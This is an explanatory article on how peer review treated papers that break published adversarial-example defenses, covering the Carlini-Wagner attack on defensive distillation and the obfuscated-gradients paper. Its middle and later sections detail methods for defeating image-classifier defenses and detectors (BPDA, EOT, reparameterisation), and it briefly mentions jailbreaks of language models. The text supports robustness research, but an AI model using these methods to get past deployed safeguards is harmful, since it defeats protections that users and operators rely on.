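# How peer review has received papers that break published adversarial defenses

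## How defenses are tested and what reviewers are asked to judge

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A defense is a change to the model, its training or its surroundings that its authors claim will resist such inputs. Researchers have proposed defenses for more than a decade, and for much of that time others have written attack papers, whose main result is that one or more published defenses fail. The reception of attack papers in peer review has varied a lot. One was rejected in 2016, while another won a best paper award in 2018 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest conferences. Understanding this variation requires knowing how researchers test defenses and what conferences ask reviewers to judge.

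### Adversarial examples and threat models

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to the photograph. The pattern changed each colour value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, so the picture looks the same to a person. The output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, went from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

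The pattern works because the attacker computes it from the model; random noise of the same size would do very little. A linear model, the simplest case, multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A photograph has many thousands of values, and the changes all push the total the same way, so they can add up to a large shift. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them, using the gradient (the direction in which changing each pixel most increases the model's error) in place of the weights.

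Whether such an image counts against a defense depends on what the defense's authors claimed. In the threat model, they state what an attacker knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. The main limit on capabilities is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. For images, authors often set it as a cap, $\epsilon$, on how much any single pixel may change. In a white-box setting the attacker knows the model and the defense in full, while in a black-box setting the attacker can at most send inputs and look at outputs, or knows a few general facts about the model.

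Carlini and colleagues hold that a defense should survive an attacker who knows how it works. They take this from cryptography, where designers assume the method is public and keep only a replaceable key secret.

An attack must also stay within the defense's threat model. If a defense's authors claim robustness to changes of up to 1.5 on some measure of distance, an attack paper has to succeed with changes below 1.5 on that same measure. Fooling the model with a different kind of change may be worth publishing, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break, because the defense's authors never claimed robustness to it. If a defense has no stated threat model, there may be no experiment that could contradict it.

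### Why a defense's score is an upper bound

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as a maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The attacker picks the change $\delta$ from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of changes that fit the budget, for instance those that move no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts somewhere inside $\mathcal{S}$, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step went over budget, and repeats.

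Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, ideally under the worst change in $\mathcal{S}$ for each input. For a large network, nobody can usually compute that change exactly, so a defense paper reports accuracy under the attacks its authors tried. The errors those attacks found still count, and a stronger attack may find more, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the real one. Mądry and colleagues wrote of the whole literature that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst case. Their own defense, which trains the model on adversarial examples, kept 46% accuracy on a standard set of small colour images under the strongest white-box attack they ran, and about 64% under weaker black-box ones. They then published the code and invited others to find attacks that lowered these figures.

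A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no allowed change to the input will fool the model. Such proofs exist for some models, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the proofs covered only specific inputs and much smaller changes than the best unproven defenses appeared to withstand.

A successful attack is much stronger evidence about a defense than a failed one, because it produces altered images that fit the budget and that anyone with the model can test. An attack can fail because the defense is good, but it can also fail because of a bug, a badly chosen step size or too few steps, or because the defense has made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. This last problem is called gradient masking, and the 2018 award-winning paper was about a kind of it called obfuscated gradients.

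The guide strongly emphasizes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they target. Researchers tuned the off-the-shelf attacks against older defenses, so there is no reason to expect the default settings to suit a new one. Carlini and colleagues considered tests that use only non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

Suppose a team publishes a defense that rounds pixel values before classification. Under a standard attack with a fixed budget, the defended model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, so the team reports 80% robust accuracy. A second team notices that rounding makes the gradient zero nearly everywhere, so the standard attack has no direction to follow. They attack again with the same budget, but compute gradients through a smooth approximation of the rounding step, and accuracy drops to 5%.

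The first team correctly measured that 800 images survived its attack, but mistakenly treated surviving that attack as robustness. An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack, so the true figure is at most 5% and could be lower. If the old attack breaks 10 of the 50 images that survived the new one, the figure is at most 4%. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring image by image.

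A careful reviewer can sometimes spot a faulty test from the defense paper alone. Attack success should rise as the attack's budget grows, and with a large enough budget the model should do no better than guessing. An attack that uses gradients should also beat one that doesn't. If a paper's results break these patterns, the most likely explanation is a weak attack. The guide, whose contributors included several researchers who had broken defenses, states that most proposed defenses were soon shown to have been tested incorrectly or incompletely.

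The same logic applies to language models, although a pixel budget doesn't make sense for them. Many of their defenses aim to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

### How a conference judges a paper

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the large ones run review in much the same way. According to ICML, its 2026 reviewers needed research experience at about the level of a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. They could expect five or six submissions and had four weeks to review them. Review was double-blind, so submissions carried no names, but authors could post their papers publicly during review. In the rebuttal that followed, authors answered the reviews, reviewers responded and authors replied once more, with a limit of 5,000 characters each time.

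An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviews, then weighs the whole exchange and recommends acceptance or rejection. The scores alone do not determine the recommendation. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), area chairs must base their summary, called a meta-review, on the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and their own assessment, a rule ICLR restated when a security incident disrupted the 2026 round. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers for the 13,763 submissions that reached a decision that year, or about five and a half reviews per paper.

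ICML asked its 2026 reviewers to rate each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality, and then give an overall recommendation. Soundness concerns whether the evidence supports the claims. Significance concerns whether the problem matters and whether others are likely to use or build on the work. Originality includes both new methods and new insight into existing ones. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, similarly asked its 2026 reviewers for separate verdicts on soundness, significance and novelty.

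Suppose the second team in the invented example submits its result. Soundness should be easy to judge, since the altered images either fool the model within the budget or they don't. Significance could also be high if other researchers have been building on the defense. The paper is weakest on originality. Its attack is ordinary PGD with one step replaced, and a well-read reviewer would have guessed its conclusion, that another defense fails against a determined attacker. A complaint that a paper's technique or finding is not new enough to publish is called a novelty objection, and a reviewer could raise it here against both the technique and the finding.

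Both supporters and critics of attack papers can cite current guidelines. ICML and NeurIPS, another of the large general conferences, both told reviewers in 2026 that originality does not require a new method, and that novel insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. An attack paper that explains why a defense failed seems to fit that description well. But ICML also named "well-known results" as one possible ground for its lowest recommendation. Attack papers might fit the "Negative Results" category at NeurIPS, but only if the result surprises people and contradicts a popular belief. NeurIPS gave the example of a proof that a linear classifier cannot separate classes with a nonlinear boundary. Such a proof could be rigorous, clear and important but would still count as unoriginal because readers already know the result.

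A broken defense can end up in the same position, partly because of past attack papers. Each successful attack makes the next one less surprising, even when it breaks a defense that people rely on. Authors can avoid the higher bar by submitting under the general category, but that doesn't change what their reviewers already believe. This wording is from 2026, so it can't explain what reviewers did in 2016 or 2018 under other instructions.

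Sometimes the lack of novelty is deliberate. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used only long-known techniques to fool current commercial models that read images. They reasoned that if the simplest attack works, a real attacker can do at least as well. They attacked deployed products, but the same argument applies to published defenses. A simple method is then more informative than a novel one, which makes it awkward for reviewers to score originality.

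### What outsiders can see of the reviews

Published reviews are the best evidence of how reviewers received an attack paper, because they include the reviewers' reasons. ICLR has the fullest record, with reviews posted publicly on OpenReview even for papers that were not accepted. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics*, a third-party compilation, has scores for 8,418 rejected and 5,134 withdrawn submissions.

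Other venues publish less of the review record. ICML's 2026 policy was to publish reviews of accepted papers, and of rejected ones only if the authors opted in. NeurIPS applied the same rule in 2025 and kept it in 2026 for its track on evaluations and datasets. Since 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, has printed a meta-review of under 500 words with every accepted paper, listing the committee's reasons for acceptance and its concerns. The organisers said they hoped reviewers would accept more papers if their criticism appeared alongside. Under its 2027 rules, the conference removes concerns that the authors deal with before publication.

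The gaps matter because novelty objections should appear most often in the reviews of rejected papers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a conference rejects 30 of 40 attack papers, 20 of them for lack of novelty, and that authors agree to publish the reviews of three of those 20. An outsider sees three such rejections and cannot tell whether that is nearly all of them or hardly any. The three are probably not typical, since authors who feel badly treated have more reason to publish their reviews.

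ICLR 2026 accepted about 39% of the papers that reached a decision, according to Paper Copilot's counts. Since most were rejected, one rejected attack paper isn't evidence of hostility to attack papers unless the reviewers objected to it for being one.

The other kinds of evidence are weaker. An award shows that a committee thought very highly of a paper, but award winners are exceptional, so they are poor evidence of how the average attack paper fares. When a conference keeps its reviews private, an author's own account is sometimes the only source for a rejection. Such accounts call for some caution because the author chooses which lines to quote and nobody else can check the rest. The place where a paper appeared is the weakest evidence, since a paper that exists only as a preprint may have failed in review or may never have been submitted anywhere.

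## The attack on defensive distillation, rejected in 2016

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) broke a defense called defensive distillation. Nicholas Carlini was then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Wagner was his adviser. One security conference rejected the paper in 2016, and another gave it an award in 2017. Everything outsiders know about the rejection comes from one of the two authors.

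### How defensive distillation works

Distillation began as a way to copy what a large network has learned into a smaller one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defense. Their networks compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

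$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_l/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. For example, if a network with only two classes gives an image a logit of 8 for "seven" and 3 for "one", the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at temperature 1, and about 51% and 49% at temperature 100.

The defender proceeds in four steps:

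1. Train a first network at a high temperature on the ordinary labels.
2. Run every training image through it at the same temperature and keep the probabilities. A badly written seven might get 60% for "seven" and 40% for "one".
3. Train a second network, of the same size and shape, to reproduce these probabilities (known as soft labels), again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network.

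Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to keep the second network from fitting its training images too closely. Small changes to an image should then change the network's output less.

They tested the defense with an attack that several of them had designed, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. They took 100 images from each of two standard datasets and tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 input values. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, distillation at temperature 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

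Papernot and colleagues also wrote that their defense would not start an arms race. They considered existing attacks close to optimal against any model, and saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowing that a network had been trained with distillation. They acknowledged that other attacks might still work. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack behind the panda image.

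### Why the gradients vanish

"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" reported that the defense reduced gradients by factors above $10^{30}$, and presented this as a sign of a smoother model. Its derivation showed that a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to the input as long as the logits keep the same values. But training rewards the network for being confident at temperature 100, which it can only achieve by making its logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST and found that the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it.

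In the two-class example, the logits would grow to 800 and 300. At temperature 100, the network is again 99.3% sure of "seven". But at temperature 1, the setting used in practice, the probability of "one" is about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. The gradient is similarly tiny and also becomes zero, so gradient-based attacks stall.

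But the network's answer depends only on which logit is largest, and dividing every logit by 100 doesn't change which one that is. An image that fools the network at temperature 100 therefore also fools it at temperature 1, so the attacker can search at temperature 100, where the gradients are usable. Papernot and colleagues had themselves noted that the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes. They believed the smoothness would carry over to temperature 1, but said this needed more formal analysis.

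Training on soft labels might still, in some other way, have made a distilled network harder to fool than an ordinary one, so someone had to test this by attacking it.

### Breaking the defense

Carlini and Wagner (2016) first broke defensive distillation in a short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, released in July 2016. They took the attack from the defense's own evaluation, divided the logits by the temperature before the softmax, and made two other small changes. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, though they cautioned that they had tuned it for distilled ones.

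The longer paper followed in August with a more general attack. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that solves

$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathcal{D}(x,\,x+\delta) + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. The first term, $\mathcal{D}$, is the size of the change. The second is a constant $c$ times a misclassification term $f$, which in its basic form is

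$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. So $f$ measures how far the wanted label trails the current leader. For the logits of 800 and 300 above, it is 500. It falls to zero once the wanted label catches up, and from then on the attacker gains nothing by pushing further and can concentrate on shrinking the change. The softmax never enters the formula, so its vanishing gradients don't matter.

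The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the search barely changes the original image, and if it is too large, the search reaches the target label by changing the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for the smallest value that worked, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each.

They chose this $f$ by comparing seven candidates, each combined with three ways of keeping pixel values in range. The size of the change differed threefold between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss and the one earlier papers had suggested most often.

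All the earlier attacks they tried failed on the distilled networks. The new ones succeeded every time, on both datasets and for three different measures of distance. This is how much change they needed on average, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
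| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The 100% success rate is not directly comparable with the defense paper's 0.45%, because Carlini and Wagner set no limit on the size of the change, while Papernot and colleagues stopped at 112 pixels. But even for the hardest wrong label, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 36 pixels on a distilled MNIST network, far below that limit.

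Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. The MNIST figures support that well. The conclusion is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the change needed to fool the network nearly doubled on two of the measures, though it was very small to begin with. The largest change to any pixel rose from about three steps to about six on the usual 255-step scale.

They supported this conclusion with two further experiments. In the first, they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and confirmed that the older attack did worse as the temperature rose. The distance their own attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). In the second, they broke the defense without using its gradients. They built adversarial examples that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence, then fed them to a distilled network. When the required confidence was high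 enough, all the examples worked on the distilled network too. Distillation did help slightly, as the examples needed about twice the confidence margin that was enough between two undefended networks.

Dividing the logits by the temperature should have made the fast gradient sign method effective again too, but the method still failed against distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they did not know why.

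### The rejection at Euro S&P

Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, recalled that he and Wagner thought the attack too simple to be impressive and first planned to send the paper to AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security. When AISec postponed its 2016 deadline, they noticed that the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy (Euro S&P), a more respected venue, had a deadline only a few days later, so they submitted the paper there.

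Two reviews arrived before the rebuttal. As Carlini remembers, one reviewer wrote a single sentence saying roughly that this was not a computer security paper and belonged at a machine-learning venue, and the other called the paper uninteresting. He and Wagner replied, and a month later the conference rejected the paper. A few of the final reviewers liked it, but most, according to Carlini, did not find it interesting. He quotes them as writing that it had "no real insights", "limited novelty" and no systematic approach to measuring robustness. They also saw no clear motivation for studying the security of machine learning.

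This account comes from the author himself, who published it about six years later. He did not keep the preliminary reviews, so he paraphrases the one-sentence review from memory. He quotes the final reviews in fragments. He doesn't say how much the paper changed before its next submission, so the reviewers may have seen a weaker version than the one people read today.

The complaint that the paper belonged elsewhere is the hardest to justify. Papernot and colleagues had published defensive distillation at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) in 2016, and the attack they used to test it at the first Euro S&P the same year. If attacking and defending neural networks both counted as security research, breaking the defense surely did too.

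The novelty objection has more merit. Carlini agrees that the attack was simple, but thinks using plain gradient descent was what the paper got most right, at a time when other researchers were designing elaborate special-purpose attacks. A reviewer who expected a security paper to contain a clever technique could in good faith have found little new in it. The July paper had also already reported that distillation was broken. Nothing Carlini quotes indicates that any reviewer knew of that paper, but one who did could have asked what the longer paper added.

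He also concedes that the paper reads as if research on attacking machine-learning models began in 2014, because he had not read the earlier work. He says some of that work had done very similar things to older kinds of model, such as decision trees. He thinks neural networks were different enough to need new methods, but a reviewer who knew the older literature had some reason to doubt the paper's originality.

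The paper's comparison of seven objectives and three distance measures was more systematic than most earlier work, despite the criticism that it lacked a systematic approach. But an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, which is less than a reviewer would have expected if they took the title to promise a way of measuring robustness.

Carlini has other criticisms of the paper that he doesn't report hearing from the reviewers. He considers the attack too complicated, with many components that each improved it by only about 5%, and thinks the simpler PGD deserved to become the standard. Two of the paper's equations contain minor errors that didn't affect the attack. He also regrets covering only small changes to an existing image, since real attackers can often make large ones.

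### The award and what followed

The paper appeared in May 2017 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had published the defense a year earlier, and won the Distinguished Student Paper Award. Within about a year of the rejection, a committee in the same discipline had reached nearly the opposite verdict on the same line of work. The award shows that a paper on this topic with a simple method could win recognition at a leading security venue. The committee may not have been rewarding the break itself, since the paper also introduced three attacks that other researchers could use.

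Other researchers did use them. Carlini wrote that by 2022 the paper had become the sixth most cited ever to appear at a computer security conference. He attributes most of this to luck and timing, and calls citations a terrible measure of impact. His paper had overtaken foundational work in cryptography that he considers about a hundred times more important. The citations are at least good evidence that the Euro S&P reviewers misjudged how much interest the paper would attract.

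Defensive distillation faded slowly, despite the attack's 100% success rate. Its creators published a revised version, which *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes as an attempt to get around gradient masking. In January 2018, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) still gave distillation a separate heading because of its popularity, and said only that Carlini and Wagner's attacks "are claimed to be successful" against it.

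### Ten detectors

Meanwhile, some researchers had tried to detect altered images so that a system could refuse them, instead of making the network classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these proposals in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and defeated them all. According to the abstract in Carlini's *List of Publications*, they did it by constructing new loss functions. The misclassification term in the objective above has to change so that the attacker also gains by getting past the detector.

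The proposals relied on properties that supposedly distinguish adversarial examples from natural images. In the abstract, Carlini and Wagner conclude more broadly that these properties are not intrinsic to adversarial examples. An attacker who knows which property a detector checks for can produce adversarial examples without it. The abstract ends with guidelines for testing future defenses.

Other researchers soon cited the ten bypassed detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, an early 2018 paper on measuring how much change a network can withstand, did so just before setting detection aside to focus on the robustness of the network itself.

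The ten-detector paper appeared at the AISec workshop and was a finalist for its best paper award. Although a workshop is a modest venue for a result that undercut ten published proposals, no public record shows that a larger conference had rejected the paper. Carlini and Wagner had also originally chosen AISec for their distillation attack in 2016, because they thought little of that result.

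## Obfuscated gradients, an ICML best paper in 2018

In January 2018, ICLR announced the papers it had accepted for that spring's conference. Eleven of them proposed ways to stop or detect adversarial examples, according to the *Wired* article *AI Has a Hallucination Problem That's Proving Tough to Fix* (Simonite, 2018). Three days after the announcement, Anish Athalye, a first-year graduate student at MIT, posted a web page claiming to have broken the defenses in seven of the new papers. He had worked with Carlini and Wagner, who had broken defensive distillation in 2016.

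In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued that all seven defenses had the same weakness, a form of gradient masking. The paper won a best paper award at ICML that summer.

### Three types of obfuscated gradient

Researchers already knew that gradient masking was an incomplete defense. In some earlier cases, it had arisen during training, when a network learned gradients that pointed the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues used the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design makes masking inevitable, and they found three types.

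Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong. A defense causes them if it includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or if it runs into numerical problems. It can also cause them when every step has a derivative, if following the gradient doesn't raise the loss in the long run.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network or in how the defense processes the image. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, but the defense then makes a new draw, and the gradient may be wrong for that one.

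Exploding and vanishing gradients usually come from depth. Some defenses clean an image by running a neural network many times and feeding each output back in. To differentiate through the whole loop, the attacker has to multiply together one factor for each round. If every factor were 0.8, 100 rounds would shrink the gradient to about two ten-billionths of its size. If every factor were 1.2, it would grow about 80 million times. (The gradients of defensive distillation vanished too, but because of its inflated logits.)

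Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masked gradients. Two are failures of the budget checks in the 2019 guide, such as an attack that doesn't always succeed with an unlimited budget. The other three come from comparing attacks: a one-step attack beats one that takes many steps, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or trying 100,000 random points within the budget turns up adversarial examples that a gradient search missed.

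Three of the ICLR papers had reported results with one of these signs. One paper's defense kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% under a black-box one. Another paper's attack had no limit on how much it could change an image, yet it fooled the strongest version of the defense on fewer than 5% of images. A third paper's unlimited attack never succeeded against its detector. If these results were in the submitted versions, ICLR's reviewers could have seen them, but anyone who hasn't learned to distrust a 0% attack success rate is likely to read it as evidence of a strong defense.

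### Getting the gradient back

Against shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues used a technique they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A network computes its answer in a forward pass, from the image to the label, and its gradient in a backward pass, from the loss back to the pixels. Suppose a defense cleans each image with a function $g$ before passing it to an ordinary classifier $f$. Cleaning should leave the image looking much the same, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat the derivative of $g$ as 1:

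$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass, then computes the backward pass as if the cleaning step had left its input unchanged. This simple version is essentially the straight-through estimator, which researchers had known since 2013. The general version also works for steps that change their input a lot. The attacker finds a smooth function that resembles the step and uses that function's derivative on the backward pass only.

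One of the broken defenses shows how this works. Buckman, Roy and colleagues, in *Thermometer Encoding*, tried to make networks behave less linearly by quantising their input, which means replacing a continuous range of values with a few fixed levels. Their defense turns each colour value $x$, between 0 and 1, into a row of $l$ digits:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

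With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.61.

In an invented example, a pixel with the value 0.58 becomes 1111100000, and the attacker can change the value by up to 0.031. The loss has a derivative of 0.4 with respect to the sixth digit, so the attacker would gain by turning that digit into a 1. This is within the limit, since the pixel only has to move just past 0.6. But the digits stay the same for every value between 0.5 and 0.6, so the exact gradient for this pixel is zero and PGD does not change it.

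Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding on the backward pass with

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\; 0),\; 1\big)$$

For the pixel at 0.58, this gives 0.48, 0.38, 0.28, 0.18, 0.08 and then five zeros. Rounding every entry up to a whole number recovers the true encoding. (The paper prints this as rounding down, which must be a slip, because that would turn every entry into zero.) The stand-in has a slope of 1 in the first five entries and 0 in the rest, so the backward pass adds up the first five derivatives and gets a positive sum, 0.6. The attacker therefore raises the pixel in steps of 0.01. When it reaches 0.61, the sixth digit of the real encoding switches on in the forward pass, and the loss rises by about 0.4.

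The attacker was partly lucky. The 0.6 came from five digits that never changed, and if the sixth derivative had been negative, the same three steps would have lowered the loss. BPDA gradients are often slightly wrong in this way, so the attack may need more steps than usual. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps and found that the errors mattered little over a long search.

If the attacker also used the stand-in on the forward pass, the network would receive 0.48 and 0.38 instead of ones, and the attacker would be searching for images that fool a different network from the defended one. Athalye and colleagues found this approach many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, another of the defenses.

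Buckman and colleagues' own attack on the encoded input left a CIFAR-10 network with thermometer encoding at 50% accuracy within a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 1% with about half the budget and to 0% with all of it. Buckman and colleagues had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples, and measured 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The network had trained only against Buckman and colleagues' comparatively weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

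### Averaging over randomness and changing the search space

Against randomised defenses, the attacker can average. Athalye had published a technique for this with other colleagues in 2017, Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If a defense applies a random transformation $t$ drawn from a distribution $T$, the attacker aims at the average output, whose gradient is the average of the individual gradients:

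$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

At each step the attacker draws a few transformations, computes a gradient for each and takes the mean.

Xie and colleagues had defended a classifier for ImageNet, a large set of photographs, by randomly enlarging each image and then randomly padding it with zeros, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Their own strongest attack used a small fixed set of combinations and left the classifier at 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". But EOT doesn't have to try every combination, because it draws fresh samples at each step, which keeps the search from fitting itself to a few of them. It cut accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on an image as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

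Reparameterisation deals with gradients that explode or vanish in a long cleaning loop $g$. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the loop would leave alone:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

The attacker then searches over $z$ and never has to differentiate through $g$.

Defense-GAN is a good example. Its creators trained a generator $G$ to produce realistic handwritten digits from a list of numbers $z$. To classify an image, the defense first searches for the $z$ whose output is closest to that image, then classifies the output instead. Athalye and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs by solving

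$$\min_z \; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the classifier gets the image wrong. This always worked, with changes somewhat under one and a half times the size needed for an undefended network.

Adversarial images that the generator could produce did not break Defense-GAN as built. In principle, Defense-GAN should return such images unchanged, but its search is imprecise and altered them enough that they no longer fooled the classifier. Part of the defense's protection therefore came from an imprecision its designers did not intend. Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

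### Nine defenses from one conference

In slides for their ICML award talk, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers at ICLR 2018, nine of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Their paper covers those nine and leaves out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Together, these account for 12 of the 13.

They tested each defense under the threat model its own authors had set. This is what they measured:

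| Defense | How it works | Gradient problem | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns colour values into rows of zeros and ones | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Flags images by their distances to neighbouring images | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
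| Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and borders at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one nearby | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generator's closest output | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
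| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples from an earlier model to the training data | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

In most of these tests, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.031, or about eight steps out of 255. The limit was 0.015 for cascade adversarial training. For the input transformations and Defense-GAN, the limit applied to the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. Several teams had also proposed combining their method with adversarial training, but the table gives the accuracy of each method alone.

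Athalye and colleagues counted the first six defenses as fully broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues withstood their attacks. Its 47% accuracy was close to the 46% its creators had reported under their own strongest attack, and they had run every check for the warning signs. Cascade adversarial training also withstood the attacks, but its creators had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy, so there was little to disprove. Ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 70% at the same perturbation budget.

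Athalye and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 1 February 2018. In its abstract, they described a study of "all defenses accepted to ICLR 2018" and reported obfuscated gradients in seven of eight. That wording was too broad, since the study had left out several accepted defenses. The later abstract gives the total as seven of nine, and describes the nine as non-certified defenses that claim white-box security. The defense added later was probably cascade adversarial training, the only one of the nine that the final paper's reference list doesn't mark as an accepted poster or talk. It doesn't obfuscate its gradients, which would explain why the number of defenses that do stayed at seven.

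Another objection to the count of seven is that LID was not proposed as a defense, as its developers told Athalye and colleagues. Without LID, the result would be six of eight. The developers had studied what distinguishes adversarial examples from ordinary images, though they also argued that their detector was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues fooled it without using knowledge of the detector, by making images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

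*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), which SAP's lead author wrote with Carlini, corrected one of the breaks. It reported that the 2018 re-implementation of SAP contained a flaw that weakened the defense, and that the original attack doesn't work on a correct version. A new use of BPDA still cuts accuracy to 0.1%, so SAP is broken, but the 0% accuracy in the 2018 paper was not valid evidence of that.

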